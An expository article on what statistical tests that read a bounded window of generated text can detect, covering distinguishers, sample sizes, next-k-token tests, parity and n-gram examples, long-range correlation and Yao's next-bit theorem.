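# Local statistical tests of generated text: what checks on a bounded window of tokens can and cannot detect

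## How a grader that reads a limited stretch of text works as a statistical test

A local statistical test of generated text evaluates a short stretch of a language model's output. Grammar checkers work this way, as do exam-style benchmarks, which mark one answer at a time, and fact checkers that look up a single claim. Evaluators like these checks because they need few resources and are easy to repeat. It is much less clear how far good scores on many short stretches justify trusting a long document, because a fifty-page report may contradict itself without containing a bad sentence. Statistics can make this question precise once the model, the text it should resemble and the check are defined mathematically.

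### Models and real text as probability distributions

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a model might split "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able". Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The cat sat on the", it may give "mat" a probability of 0.3 and "sofa" 0.1. To generate text, a program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats.

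Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of a whole document. If "Good" has probability 0.2 as the first token and "morning" has probability 0.5 after it, the two-token document "Good morning" has probability 0.1. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, build their theory on this step. For a document x of n tokens, and a model q, they write

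$$q(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} q(x_i \mid x_1 \ldots x_{i-1}).$$

A language model is a probability distribution over documents, and any distribution over documents determines next-token probabilities. The two descriptions contain the same information, but computing next-token probabilities from the distribution over documents requires summing over every possible continuation, which no computer can do for long texts.

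We also treat the documents that the model learned from as random draws from a distribution, called the training distribution and written p. If 2% of the documents are recipes, a draw from p is a recipe with probability 0.02. This is an idealisation. Nobody can write p down, and we only have samples from it. "Real text" below means such a sample.

Training pushes q towards p by lowering the next-token loss, the average negative log probability that the model gives to each actual next token of real text:

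$$L(q) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q(x_i \mid x_1 \ldots x_{i-1})\right].$$

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that actually follow. With base-2 logarithms, the losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits, which average 2 bits. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

Even a perfect model has some loss, because real text is partly unpredictable. The KL divergence from p to q measures only the avoidable part. It is the average, over real documents, of the logarithm of p(x)/q(x), and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. For example, if a model gives a fair coin a 0.75 probability of heads, its loss is 0.837 nats per toss. The coin's entropy, which measures its unpredictability, accounts for 0.693 of that, and the KL divergence is the remaining 0.144. Cao and Vempala prove the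 same identity for documents, with n times the loss equal to the entropy of p plus the KL divergence.

Values of this loss for leading models became public in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's figures. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed perplexity, the exponential of the loss, as a measure for comparing models across companies. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains that the figures cover 13 models and come from a fixed set of held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed model. If these are nats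 per token, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 0.37 for GPT-3.5 to 0.47 for the unnamed model. Nobody knows the entropy of that code, or therefore how far any of the models is from perfect. But the entropy cancels when one loss is subtracted from another, so KL divergence from the distribution of that code also fell by 0.23 per token.

These numbers describe a model before its final training. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. An assistant is no longer supposed to write like a random page of its training data, so an evaluator will usually want another standard of comparison, such as answers by competent professionals. The mathematics of testing works for any two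 sources of text, so the results below still hold when p stands for that other standard. Theorems that assume low loss on the training distribution do not carry over so easily.

### A benchmark is a distinguisher

A distinguisher is a function d that outputs 0 or 1 for a piece of text. Its advantage is the difference between the rates at which it outputs 1 on two sources. The idea comes from cryptography and the theory of pseudorandomness, where the two sources might be a cipher's output and truly random bits. Cao and Vempala point out that the usual evaluations of language models for correctness, factuality or logical coherence fit the same definition. A pass/fail grader, for example, is a distinguisher that outputs 1 when it finds a fault.

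If a grader of medical answers fails 3% of the answers physicians wrote and 8% of those the model wrote, its advantage is the difference, 0.05. Some of the 3% will be physicians' mistakes and some will be the grader's, but that doesn't affect the calculation.

Published benchmark results tend to report only the second rate, for example as an accuracy of 92% (an error rate of 8%). The real answers are often the answer key itself, which passes by construction, so the first rate is zero and the advantage equals the model's error rate. If the key contains wrong entries, they pass too, and the advantage partly measures how often the model fails to repeat the key's mistakes.

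Advantage measures how differently a grader treats two sources, which does not always reflect their quality. A strict grader that fails 40% of the model's answers and 40% of the physicians' has no advantage. A spelling checker that flags 8% of human paragraphs and 3% of the model's has the same advantage as the medical grader, although here the model's spelling is better. Cao and Vempala handle the sign of the gap by swapping the distinguisher's outputs, so only the size of the gap counts.

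Checking is also often easier than writing. Their example is a logic puzzle in which the solver must find values for the true/false variables in a long formula that make the formula true. No known method solves all such puzzles quickly, but anyone can test a proposed solution by substituting it into the formula. A small, simple grader can therefore detect a failure that a much larger model cannot avoid.

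### How many samples a test needs

An advantage of 0.05 helps little with a single answer. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the answer comes from a physician or the model. Someone who guesses "model" when the grader fails the answer and "physician" when it passes is right 52.5% of the time. Grading many answers from the same source makes the guess more accurate.

Holden and Lyons (2018), in *Lower bounds for trace reconstruction*, a paper on recovering bit strings from damaged copies, collect the standard results on how many. Grade m independent answers, compute the fraction that fail, and compare it with the midpoint between the two known rates, here 5.5%. Random variation in that fraction shrinks like 1 over the square root of m. It has to become smaller than the advantage a, and so m has to be of the order of 1/a². The exact guarantee is that

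$$m \geq \frac{2}{a^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\varepsilon}$$

answers are enough to keep the two error probabilities (calling the model a physician, and the reverse) to a sum of at most ε. With a = 0.05 and ε = 0.05 this comes to about 2,950 answers.

That figure is conservative because the guarantee holds for any two rates 0.05 apart. Rates near zero vary less from sample to sample than rates near one half. By the usual normal approximation, distinguishing 3% from 8% takes about 300 answers, while distinguishing 50% from 55% takes about 1,500. In practice, the evaluator also has to estimate the physicians' rate, which takes more work. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of answers needed when the rates stay in the middle of the range.

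The exception is a source that never fails. If physicians passed every time and the model failed 5% of the time, one failure would show that the answers came from the model, and 59 answers would give a 95% chance of seeing one. Holden and Lyons show that the number of answers needed in this case is of the order of 1/a, which is much smaller than 1/a² when the advantage a is small. Graders that check a rule real text always follows therefore need far fewer answers than graders that detect a difference in frequency.

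The largest advantage any test can have in distinguishing two sources is their total variation distance, which is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute difference in probability. If the test can read only part of each text, the limit is the total variation distance between the distributions of that part. This distance can be zero even when the distance between the whole texts is large, and then the test cannot distinguish the sources however many samples it reads.

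### Cao and Vempala's next-k-token distinguisher

Cao and Vempala's definition of a next-k-token distinguisher specifies what a test that checks long documents a little at a time may read, where it starts, and who wrote the text before that point. The distinguisher takes a position i and a document, and outputs 0 or 1. Its output may depend only on the prefix, meaning all the tokens before position i, and the window, meaning the k tokens that begin at i. The following procedure defines the distinguisher's advantage.

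1. Draw a real document y from p.
2. Cut it at position i. Keep the real prefix and let the model q write a continuation.
3. Run the distinguisher on the model's first k tokens after the cut and on the k tokens that really stood there, and subtract the second output from the first.
4. Average over all n positions, over the model's random choices and over real documents.

In symbols, with y₍<i₎ for the prefix of y before position i,

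$$a(d,p,q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[d_i(x)\mid x_{<i}=y_{<i}\big]-d_i(y)\Big)\right].$$

Here d_i is the distinguisher applied at position i. Near the end of the document, where fewer than k tokens remain, the window is shorter.

The test is stronger than the word "local" suggests because the distinguisher can use the whole prefix. With k = 10, it judges only ten new tokens, but it may compare them with a name or date that appeared 10,000 tokens earlier.

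With a real prefix, the model starts at every position from text it did not write. The test therefore cannot detect a tenth paragraph that goes wrong because the model's third was slightly off, since the third paragraph is always real. Letting the model write all ten paragraphs and then grading the last is a different test, and the model may well do worse on it.

Averaging over positions dilutes rare faults. If model text differs from real text only in what the model writes at one particular position, at most k of the n windows contain that position. Under this definition, no distinguisher can then have an advantage above k/n, however glaring the fault. The formula also keeps the sign of each gap, so gaps of +0.1 throughout the first half of a document and −0.1 throughout the second half average to zero. A better distinguisher would avoid this cancellation by swapping its outputs after the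 midpoint, which it can do because it receives i as an input.

Cao and Vempala chose this form because they could prove that, under conditions on the size of the model and of the distinguisher, training for low next-token loss leaves every such test with little advantage. An evaluator can choose another form, such as reporting the gap at each position separately.

### What the grader may consult

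In practice, graders differ in what text they can see, which determines the faults they can find in the same ten or twenty new tokens. For example, a model might be writing a long report on a town's finances. On the first page, it wrote that the council has nine members and that the report would compare three ways of paying for a bridge. On page 40, it has to describe a vote.

| Access | What the grader reads | A fault it can find | A fault it misses |
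|---|---|---|---|
| Window alone | The new sentence | "The motion passed by five votes to six" | "The motion passed by six votes to five", in a council of nine |
| Prefix plus window | The report so far and the new sentence | Eleven votes in a council of nine | "Five votes to four", when the actual vote was seven to two |
| Window plus outside reference | The new sentence and the council's minutes | The wrong result of the vote | A clash with the report's own earlier pages on a matter that the minutes leave out |
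| Whole document | All fifty pages, from first to last | Two ways of paying for the bridge where the opening promised three | The wrong result of the vote, if the report is consistent about it |

A grader can catch grammatical errors and some errors of meaning from the window alone. Cao and Vempala mention that windows of four or more tokens easily expose a trigram model, which predicts each token from the two before it. A fact checker with an encyclopedia and a benchmark with an answer key also have an outside reference, which lets them catch false statements that read well. The reference doesn't help them catch a document whose individual statements are all true but whose argument is incoherent.

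A grader that sees the prefix as well as the window can still miss the absence of the bridge's third option, for two reasons. First, the omission becomes visible only at the end of the report, where the prefix and window together cover the whole text. Until then, the model could still discuss the third option in a later window, and an average over all positions gives the final windows very little weight. Second, the prefix in Cao and Vempala's test is real text, written by someone who had presumably covered at least two options by then and was on the way to the third. Access to the whole document avoids both problems, because the end gets full weight and the grader reads only text the model wrote.

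Graders can combine these kinds of access, and a careful human editor with a library has all of them. The cost rises accordingly.

### The even-parity example

We can calculate the difference exactly in a small artificial example. Source A produces n random bits, each 0 or 1 with probability one half. Source B produces n−1 bits the same way, then sets the last bit so that the total number of ones is even. B stands for the real text, and A stands for a model that has learned everything about that text except the rule that the number of ones is even.

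With n = 3, source B produces 000, 011, 101 and 110, each a quarter of the time. If any one position is hidden, the remaining two bits are 00, 01, 10 and 11, each a quarter of the time, as in source A. The same holds for any n. For each pattern of n−1 visible bits, exactly one value of the hidden bit makes the total even, so every pattern is equally likely. A grader that scores each stretch of up to n−1 bits on its own, without the prefix, therefore has zero advantage, no matter how many samples it scores.

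A grader that reads the whole string counts the ones and outputs 1 if the count is odd. It never outputs 1 on a string from source B, and it does so half the time on strings from source A. Its advantage is therefore 1/2, which equals the total variation distance between the sources, so no test can have a larger advantage. Given five strings from the model, the grader has a 97% chance of failing at least one.

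Now give a next-k-token distinguisher the same task. It receives a real prefix and k new bits. As long as the window stops short of the last bit, the new bits are random in both sources whatever the prefix, and the gap is zero. The window reaches the last bit from only k starting positions, the final ones. There the prefix and window form a complete string: the real continuation always makes the total even, while the model's continuation does so half the time. The gap is 1/2 at k positions and zero at the other n−k, and the averaged advantage is

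$$\frac1n\left(k\cdot\frac12\right)=\frac{k}{2n}.$$

For n = 1000 and k = 10 this is 0.005, a hundredth of the value for the whole-document check. Since real text never breaks the rule, the number of samples needed is on the order of 1/a rather than 1/a². Even so, an evaluator who picks positions at random needs about 600 continuations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. An evaluator who runs the same check but knows to look at the end needs only five.

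The fault barely raises the loss. The model treats the forced last bit as a coin flip, so the KL divergence is exactly one bit per document, or 0.69 nats, for any n. For n = 1000, the excess loss is about 0.0007 nats per token. The slower of the two yearly declines in OpenAI's figures is about thirty times as large, if those figures are in nats. Cao and Vempala also give a general upper bound of √(k·KL/(2n)) on the advantage of any next-k-token distinguisher. The bound is 0.059 here, well above the actual advantage of 0.005.

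Check digits in book numbers and bank account numbers behave like the parity example, because the last digit depends on all the others. A column of figures with a total at the bottom is close. Most long-range structure in prose is looser and leaves many partial clues along the way, so a test on part of the text has some advantage, whereas it has none in the parity example.

Cryptographers build such sources deliberately. In *Symmetric Bounded Indistinguishability*, Williamson (2026) calls two sources k-wise indistinguishable if no test that reads k positions, adjacent or not, has any advantage. Strings of n bits with an even number of ones and those with an odd number are indistinguishable in this sense for k = n−1, but counting the ones in all n bits always tells them apart. (The advantage is 1 here, not 1/2, because every string from the odd source breaks the rule.) To split a one-bit secret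 among n people, someone can give each person one bit of an even string if the secret has one value, or of an odd string if it has the other. Any n−1 of them can pool their bits and learn nothing about the secret.

Reading somewhat more of the text may not help much either. Williamson studies symmetric sources, in which the probability of a string depends only on how many ones it contains. If two such sources have identical distributions on every set of half the positions, a test that reads 90% of the positions has an advantage in telling them apart that shrinks exponentially with string length.

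Written language is not symmetric, because word order matters, and the right extra access can abruptly increase a test's advantage. Suppose that in real strings bit 500 always repeats bit 1 and all the other bits are random, while the model writes only random bits. Without the prefix, a test on a 499-bit window has no advantage wherever the window is placed, while a test on a 500-bit window starting at the first bit can have an advantage of 1/2. With the prefix, a one-bit window is enough if it falls on position 500.

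## What counts of short word sequences can and cannot show

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens. If each word is one token, "out of her" is a trigram, or 3-gram. To compare a model's output with real text, an evaluator can count how often each n-gram occurs in both and look for differences. This is the simplest test that uses only the window. It requires no prefix, reference work or understanding of the text, and a computer can run it on billions of words. It is also one of the few tests for which we can work out exactly what goes undetected, because we can build a text generator that matches real text only in its n-gram counts.

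### Shannon's approximations to English

Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) presented a series of random texts, each closer to English than the last. Choosing among 26 letters and a space with equal probability gave strings like "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ". Matching the frequencies of single letters gave "OCRO HLI RGWR", and matching those of three-letter sequences gave "IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT FROURE". Matching the frequencies of word pairs gave a text that begins "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER".

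Shannon generated text with realistic letter-pair frequencies by using a book instead of a frequency table. He opened the book at random and wrote down a letter, then turned to another page, read until he met that letter again, and wrote down the one after it. Repeating this with each new letter produces pairs about as often as they occur in the book. The same method works for words. He stopped at word pairs because three-word sequences would have taken an enormous amount of labour.

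He also noticed that the samples looked reasonable over about twice the length he had matched. In the word-pair text, stretches of four or more words could usually fit into a sensible sentence, and one stretch of ten words reads quite naturally. A test applied to four words at a time would therefore detect few problems in such a text, even though the text is meaningless.

### Why matching the counts is always possible

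A Markov model of order m predicts each token from the m tokens before it, so a trigram model has order 2. A source of text is stationary if the probability of any given token sequence is the same at every position. Real documents are only roughly stationary, since openings differ from endings, but the assumption fits fairly well for a long text entered at a random point.

For any stationary source, a Markov model of order k−1 can reproduce the frequency of every k-token sequence exactly. Write p(x₁…x_k) for the real frequency of a sequence, and let the model choose each new token with probability

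$$q(x_k \mid x_1 \ldots x_{k-1}) = \frac{p(x_1 \ldots x_k)}{p(x_1 \ldots x_{k-1})}.$$

1. Draw the first k−1 tokens with their real frequencies.
2. Add a token using the formula. Multiplying the two probabilities gives p(x₁…x_k), so the first k tokens have the right frequencies.
3. Drop the first token. The remaining k−1 tokens also have the right frequencies, because adding up the correct k-token frequencies over all possible first tokens leaves the correct frequencies for the rest. Stationarity makes these the same at position 2 as at position 1.
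4. The next token therefore starts from the same situation as the last one, and the argument repeats for the whole text.

It follows that no test on k tokens alone has any advantage against this model, even if the test uses something other than counts. The same limit applies to a professor of English or a much larger language model reading isolated k-token snippets.

Generated text can match real text on counts of three-word sequences and still differ on counts of four-word sequences. Suppose the real text consists of two sentences, "she was losing her mind." and "he was losing his mind.", in random order and equally often. A trigram model chooses between "her" and "his" based only on "was losing", so half of its sentences mix the pronouns, as in "she was losing his mind". Every three-word sequence in that sentence is as frequent in the real text as in the model's output, but the four-word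 sequence "she was losing his" never occurs in the real text.

Each sentence has six tokens, including the full stop, so one four-token window in six starts at the beginning of a sentence. Half of those windows contain a mismatch, which gives a four-token test an advantage of 1/12. Since the real text never mixes the pronouns, 35 randomly placed windows give a 95% chance of catching the model. Three-token windows would not catch it, however many were used. This is why Cao and Vempala's claim that short windows expose a trigram model refers to windows of four or more tokens.

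### A pronoun eight words back

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use a longer version of the same problem. The two prompts are "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The correct endings are "her mind" and "his mind", and each prompt comes up half the time. Trigram models, which dominated the field in the 1980s and 1990s, use only the words "out of" at this point. They must therefore treat both prompts alike. Let h be the probability that the model writes "her mind" and g the probability that it writes "his mind". Then

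$$\text{error rate} = \tfrac12(1-h)+\tfrac12(1-g) = 1-\tfrac{h+g}{2} \;\geq\; \tfrac12,$$

because h and g cannot add up to more than 1.

Kalai and colleagues get the same figure from a general theorem relating errors in generating answers to errors in classifying them. If every prompt has exactly one correct answer among C choices, the model's error rate is at least 2(1−1/C) times the lowest error rate achievable by using its probabilities to sort correct answers from wrong ones. A trigram model gives "her mind" the same probability after both prompts, so the lowest sorting error rate is 1/2. With C = 2, the bound is 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2.

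The same bound applies to longer n-grams. "She" stands eight words before "her", so any model that uses seven or fewer preceding words cannot take "she" into account when it predicts "her". A 9-gram model can, but not in a longer sentence that puts more words between the two.

The figure of one half depends on the two prompts being equally common. If 80% of the prompts began with "He", a trigram model could always write "his mind" and be wrong only 20% of the time. But "out of her" would never appear in its output, so a trigram count would reveal the change. A model that keeps the true proportions would pass this test but make more mistakes. It would write "his" 80% of the time after either prompt and be wrong in 32% of cases (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

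### Rules that check every short window

Instead of counting sequences, some checkers compare each window with a list of permitted or forbidden sequences and reject a text if any window breaks the rule. In formal language theory, which studies sets of strings defined by exact rules, the set of texts that such a checker accepts is called strictly local. A set is strictly k-local if a text belongs to it exactly when every window of k tokens is on a permitted list, with the start and end of the text marked by their own tokens. Robert McNaughton and Seymour Papert studied these sets around 1970, and James Rogers and Geoffrey Pullum later set out a simple way to recognise them.

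If a strictly k-local rule accepts two texts that share a stretch of k−1 tokens, it must also accept the two texts made by swapping what follows that stretch. A window of k tokens is too short to include tokens from both before and after the shared stretch, so every window in the new texts already occurred in one of the originals.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives two correct sentences, "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind", which share the seven words between the pronouns. Any rule that checks eight words at a time and accepts both must also accept "She lost it and was completely out of his mind", because every eight-word sequence in it appears in one of the correct sentences. A nine-word rule can reject that sentence. But English allows any number of words between the pronoun and the end of the idiom, so for every k,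 a k-word rule fails on some longer pair of sentences, which means that pronoun agreement in English isn't strictly local for any window length.

Counting sequences gives more information than checking them against a permitted list, since it also detects sequences that occur too often or too rarely. But it has the same limit, because the Markov model of order k−1 matches the correct count for every window and still produces the swapped sentences.

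### The cost of a wider window

Making the window wide enough for the sentences at hand is difficult because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the window's length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible trigrams. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports that Meta trained its small model Llama 3.2 1B on up to 9 trillion tokens. Even if no trigram occurred twice, a text of that size would contain only about 7% of the possible trigrams. There are about 2 × 10⁴² possible nine-token sequences.

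Most of those sequences are gibberish, so a fairer comparison counts only the plausible ones. Shannon proved that a source with an entropy of H bits per symbol has roughly 2^(HN) reasonably probable sequences of length N. If each word added 6 bits, there would be 2⁵⁴, or 1.8 × 10¹⁶, plausible nine-word sequences. That is 2,000 times as many as a text of 9 trillion words can contain.

An evaluator who counts long sequences finds that most occur once or never. A nine-word sequence missing from the reference corpus may be an error, or it may be an ordinary sentence that nobody had written before. Human writing also contains many sequences that are missing from the corpus. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon warned that once estimates include structure across paragraphs and chapters, they become more erratic and uncertain and depend more on the type of text.

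Markov models with long contexts have the same shortage of data, which makes them copy their training text. When a long context occurs only once in the corpus, the model has only one possible continuation. Lippi, Montemurro and colleagues (2018), in *Natural Language Statistical Features of LSTM-generated Texts*, trained character-level Markov models on 24 million characters of Charles Dickens. The longest passage copied from Dickens was 19 characters at order 2, 73 at order 10 and 125 at order 12. For comparison, the longest passage that *Oliver Twist* shares with five other Dickens novels is 45 characters.

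### Scores based on overlapping sequences

Evaluators have often used n-grams to score quality directly. BLEU, for many years the standard automatic score for machine translation, counts how many of a translation's one- to four-word sequences also occur in an outside reference, a human translation of the same sentence. It also penalizes translations that are too short.

Open-ended writing has no such reference, because no single text is the right answer. An evaluator might instead measure what share of the generated four-word sequences occur anywhere in a large collection of real text. On average, a plain 5-gram model with the correct counts scores as well as new human writing, because it produces every four-word sequence at the human rate. In practice, it may score even higher, because its counts come from a finite corpus, and if the collection overlaps with that corpus, repeating the shared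 text raises the score. Word order beyond the window also has almost no effect, which is why ROUGE, a similar score for summaries, hardly changes when someone rearranges the sentences.

Lippi and colleagues tried an authorship test on generated text. The test compares how often each short sequence of characters occurs in two documents, and scholars had used it successfully to identify newspaper articles by Antonio Gramsci. Lippi and colleagues used it to distinguish Dickens from Robert Louis Stevenson, with 30 samples of 10,000 characters from each. It worked very well on the real samples, but it also attributed Markov text to Dickens with confidence once the order reached 6, although a sample of order 6 reads "mob gathering which the after all the adorned to nod it, Sir!" Lippi and colleagues put this down to the amount of copying. The test detected Dickens's habits of spelling and vocabulary,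 but a high score was no evidence that the text was readable.

### Faults that counts do find

Counts remain useful for detecting faults that change the frequency of short sequences. Many of these faults depend on the temperature, the number by which the program divides the model's raw scores before turning them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, lower values favour the most likely tokens, and higher values make unlikely tokens more probable.

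At low temperatures, models tend to repeat themselves. Mikhaylovskiy (*States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them*, 2025) had two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini, continue the opening of *Moby-Dick* at a range of temperatures, with ten texts for each. At a temperature of 0.1, one Qwen text looped through being "in the act of devouring" a man, then a whale, then a ship, then a man again. Mikhaylovskiy measured the similarity between words 1 to 100 words apart and found that such loops disappeared fairly abruptly at a temperature of about 0.8 in both models.

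The evaluator has to count word sequences within each document to catch loops like the *Moby-Dick* one reliably. Every short window in that loop is grammatical, and if a thousand documents each repeat a different phrase, the frequencies in the combined collection may look normal. Counting within a single document makes the problem obvious, because the same six words appear hundreds of times. This is already a whole-document test, although it takes very little computation.

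Copying is just as easy to find if the evaluator has access to the training text. The evaluator searches for the longest sequence that occurs in both the training text and the generated text. For the neural network that Lippi and colleagues trained on Dickens, this sequence was 40 to 60 characters long at temperatures between 0.4 and 1.2, close to the 45 characters found when comparing different parts of Dickens's own writing.

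Word frequencies can also show that a model wrote a text. In natural text, the second most common word occurs roughly half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on, a pattern called Zipf's law. The network's word frequencies matched Dickens's most closely at temperatures of 0.8 to 0.9. At lower temperatures it overused common words, and at higher ones its word frequencies were more even.

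But passing this test means little, because Markov text of every order from 2 to 12 came close to Dickens's curve. Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2017), in *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?*, recall an old result that even random typing produces a frequency curve of roughly this shape when the space bar separates the "words".

### Correlations across thousands of words

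Scheibner and colleagues measured how much structure in real English lies beyond the reach of these counts by giving language models more and more of a text and recording how well they predicted what came next. If English were a Markov source of some order, the predictions would stop improving once the models had that much context. On web pages, the predictions were still improving at about 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens, which is a longer window than any counting test will ever have. Poems were an exception and seemed to level off.

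But a test can look for long-range correlation by comparing words or characters that are far apart and ignoring everything between them. Scheibner and colleagues did this for pairs of characters and found a weak but measurable dependence at distances of thousands of characters. The number of possible pairs stays small at any distance, so the data don't become too sparse, as they do for long n-grams.

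Markov text does badly on tests of long-range correlation. *Autocorrelations Decay in Texts and Applicability Limits of Language Models* (Mikhaylovskiy and Churilov, 2023) restates a theorem by Henry Lin and Max Tegmark that correlations in a Markov process cannot fade as a power of the distance and usually fade exponentially. For example, if each bit in a string copies the previous bit with probability 0.9 and otherwise flips it, the correlation is 0.8 to the power of the distance, which is 0.11 at distance 10 and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ at distance 100. Correlations in literature fade far more slowly. *Long-Range Correlation Underlying Childhood Language and Generative Models* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2018) reports a correlation in *Les Misérables* that only halves each time the distance grows tenfold.

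Her method works on the gaps between rare words. In "Oh Romeo Romeo wherefore art thou Romeo", the gaps from each "Romeo" to the next are 1 and 4 words. For a whole book, the method marks the rarest sixteenth of the words, lists the gaps between them, and checks whether short gaps tend to occur near other short gaps. They do in real books, because rare words cluster. A text generated from the word pairs of *Les Misérables* did not show this pattern. She also shuffled the words in a small child's transcribed speech, which leaves every word's frequency unchanged, and the shuffled text did not show the pattern either.

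The clustering comes largely from subject matter. Altmann, Cristadoro and Degli Esposti (2012), in *On the origin of long-range correlations in texts*, show that when a topic comes and goes, so do the words associated with it and the letters in those words. In *War and Peace*, the word "prince" appears in bursts. The letter "e" doesn't, but its positions are still correlated over long distances because of words like "prince". Randomly shuffling the positions removes this correlation. This is why researchers can detect long-range structure even in a sequence of vowels and consonants.

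Two early studies of neural text reached opposite conclusions. Both used LSTMs, networks that carry a memory forward as they process text and that were common before transformers.

| | Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii | Lippi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main training text | Shakespeare, 4 million characters | Dickens, 24 million characters |
| Network | Three layers of 256 units | Two layers of 1,024 cells |
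| Memory | The last 128 characters | Carried forward without a reset |
| Statistic | Gaps between rare words | Fluctuations in character ranks over 100 to 10,000 characters |
| Result | Correlation near zero at every distance | Close to Dickens at temperatures of 0.5 to 1.0 |

The difference in memory probably matters a good deal. A network that chooses each character using only the previous 128 is an unusually compact Markov model of order 128. It reproduced Shakespeare's frequencies for sequences of one to five words well, but its text had no long-range correlation, as the theory of Markov models suggests. Lippi and colleagues also varied how far back training could adjust their network's memory. When they cut this from 100 characters to 10, the correlations fell sharply at temperatures of 0.7 and above. At 1,000 characters, the correlations came much closer to those in Dickens. The larger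 corpus may also have helped, and the statistics aren't equivalent, so the studies don't show which cause was the main one.

Transformers also have a maximum context, so they are technically Markov models too. Mikhaylovskiy and Churilov conclude from this and other evidence that transformers may have limits on long texts. The theorem alone only weakly supports that conclusion, because it describes what happens at distances much greater than the model's memory. A model that can use hundreds of thousands of tokens may never write a text long enough for the exponential decline to appear.

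In Mikhaylovskiy's experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini, text generated at temperatures of 0.7 to 1.0 had correlations like those of literature up to about 2,000 words, but not at greater distances. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) similarly summarizes the wider research as finding that low temperatures can produce repetition, high ones incoherence, and intermediate ones mostly natural statistics, including long-range structure. Both models in Mikhaylovskiy's experiment are tiny by 2026 standards, so the 2,000-word limit may not apply to the leading models.

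A text can have a natural correlation curve without being coherent. Tanaka-Ishii tested the Simon model, a simple generator that usually picks its next word at random from the words it has already produced and occasionally adds a new one. Its output has strong long-range correlation but no grammar. Three-word counts would easily expose it, but another generator could do well on both tests by using a separate trigram table for each chapter of a novel and generating the chapters in order. The text would keep the novel's three-word frequencies, and its topics and their rare words would still vary from chapter to chapter. But it would also contain incoherent sentences like "She lost it and was completely out of his mind".

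## What low next-token loss guarantees about tests on k tokens

A trigram model that writes "she was losing his mind" fails a four-token test because it gives "his" and "her" equal probability where the real text allows only one of them. Anyone who notices the mismatch can correct those probabilities and so lower the model's next-token loss. Cao and Vempala use this connection to prove, roughly, that if training has brought the loss so low that a somewhat larger model could hardly improve on it, then no small test on k tokens has much advantage in telling the model's text from real text.

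### Yao's theorem on next-bit prediction

The oldest part of the argument comes from cryptography. A pseudorandom generator is a program that expands a short random seed into a long string of bits that should look random. Cryptographers had two definitions of success: either no efficient program can predict the next bit from the earlier ones noticeably more than half the time, or no efficient program can tell the whole string from coin flips. Andrew Yao showed that the two definitions are equivalent. Most authors cite his 1982 paper for this theorem, but Reyzin points out in *Pseudorandom Generators* that the paper doesn't contain it. Yao seems to have found the proof later and never published it.

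A program that predicts bits better than chance is itself a test, so one direction is easy. The other direction requires turning any test into a predictor. Suppose a test outputs 1 more often on the generator's strings of length l than on coin flips, with advantage a.

1. Make mixed strings whose first i bits come from the generator and whose remaining bits are coin flips, for every i from 0 to l.
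2. As i goes from 0 to l, the rate at which the test outputs 1 rises by a in total. At some step, say from j to j+1 generator bits, it must rise by at least a/l.
3. To predict bit j+1, take the first j bits from the generator, guess the next one at random, fill the rest with coin flips and run the test.
4. If the test outputs 1, keep the guess. Otherwise reverse it. The result is right with probability at least 1/2 + a/l.

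A test with a 5% advantage on 1,000 bits therefore gives a predictor that is right at least 50.005% of the time at some position. In the even-parity example, the test's whole advantage comes from the last bit, which the predictor always gets right.

### Why guessing is not enough for text

Yao's theorem compares a source with fair coin flips, but the next token of a text is rarely a fair coin flip. *Universal Tests for Nonuniform Distributions* (Schrift and Shamir, 1993) shows that the obvious extension to biased bits fails. Suppose each bit except the last is 1 with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The last bit is 1 with probability 0.8 if the string begins with 01, 0.6 if it begins with 10, and 0.7 otherwise. The best guess for the last bit is always 1, which is right 70% of the time, the same as for independent bits with the same bias. Yet a test that looks for strings beginning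 with 01 and ending in 1 distinguishes this source from independent bits with an advantage of 0.021.

To remedy this, Schrift and Shamir run the same predictor on the source and on the model and compare its success rates. They prove that the source and model are indistinguishable exactly when no efficient predictor succeeds noticeably more often on one than on the other. Even a poor predictor can expose the difference. In the example, a predictor that guesses 1 after 01 and 0 after everything else is right 42.6% of the time on the source and 38.4% on independent bits.

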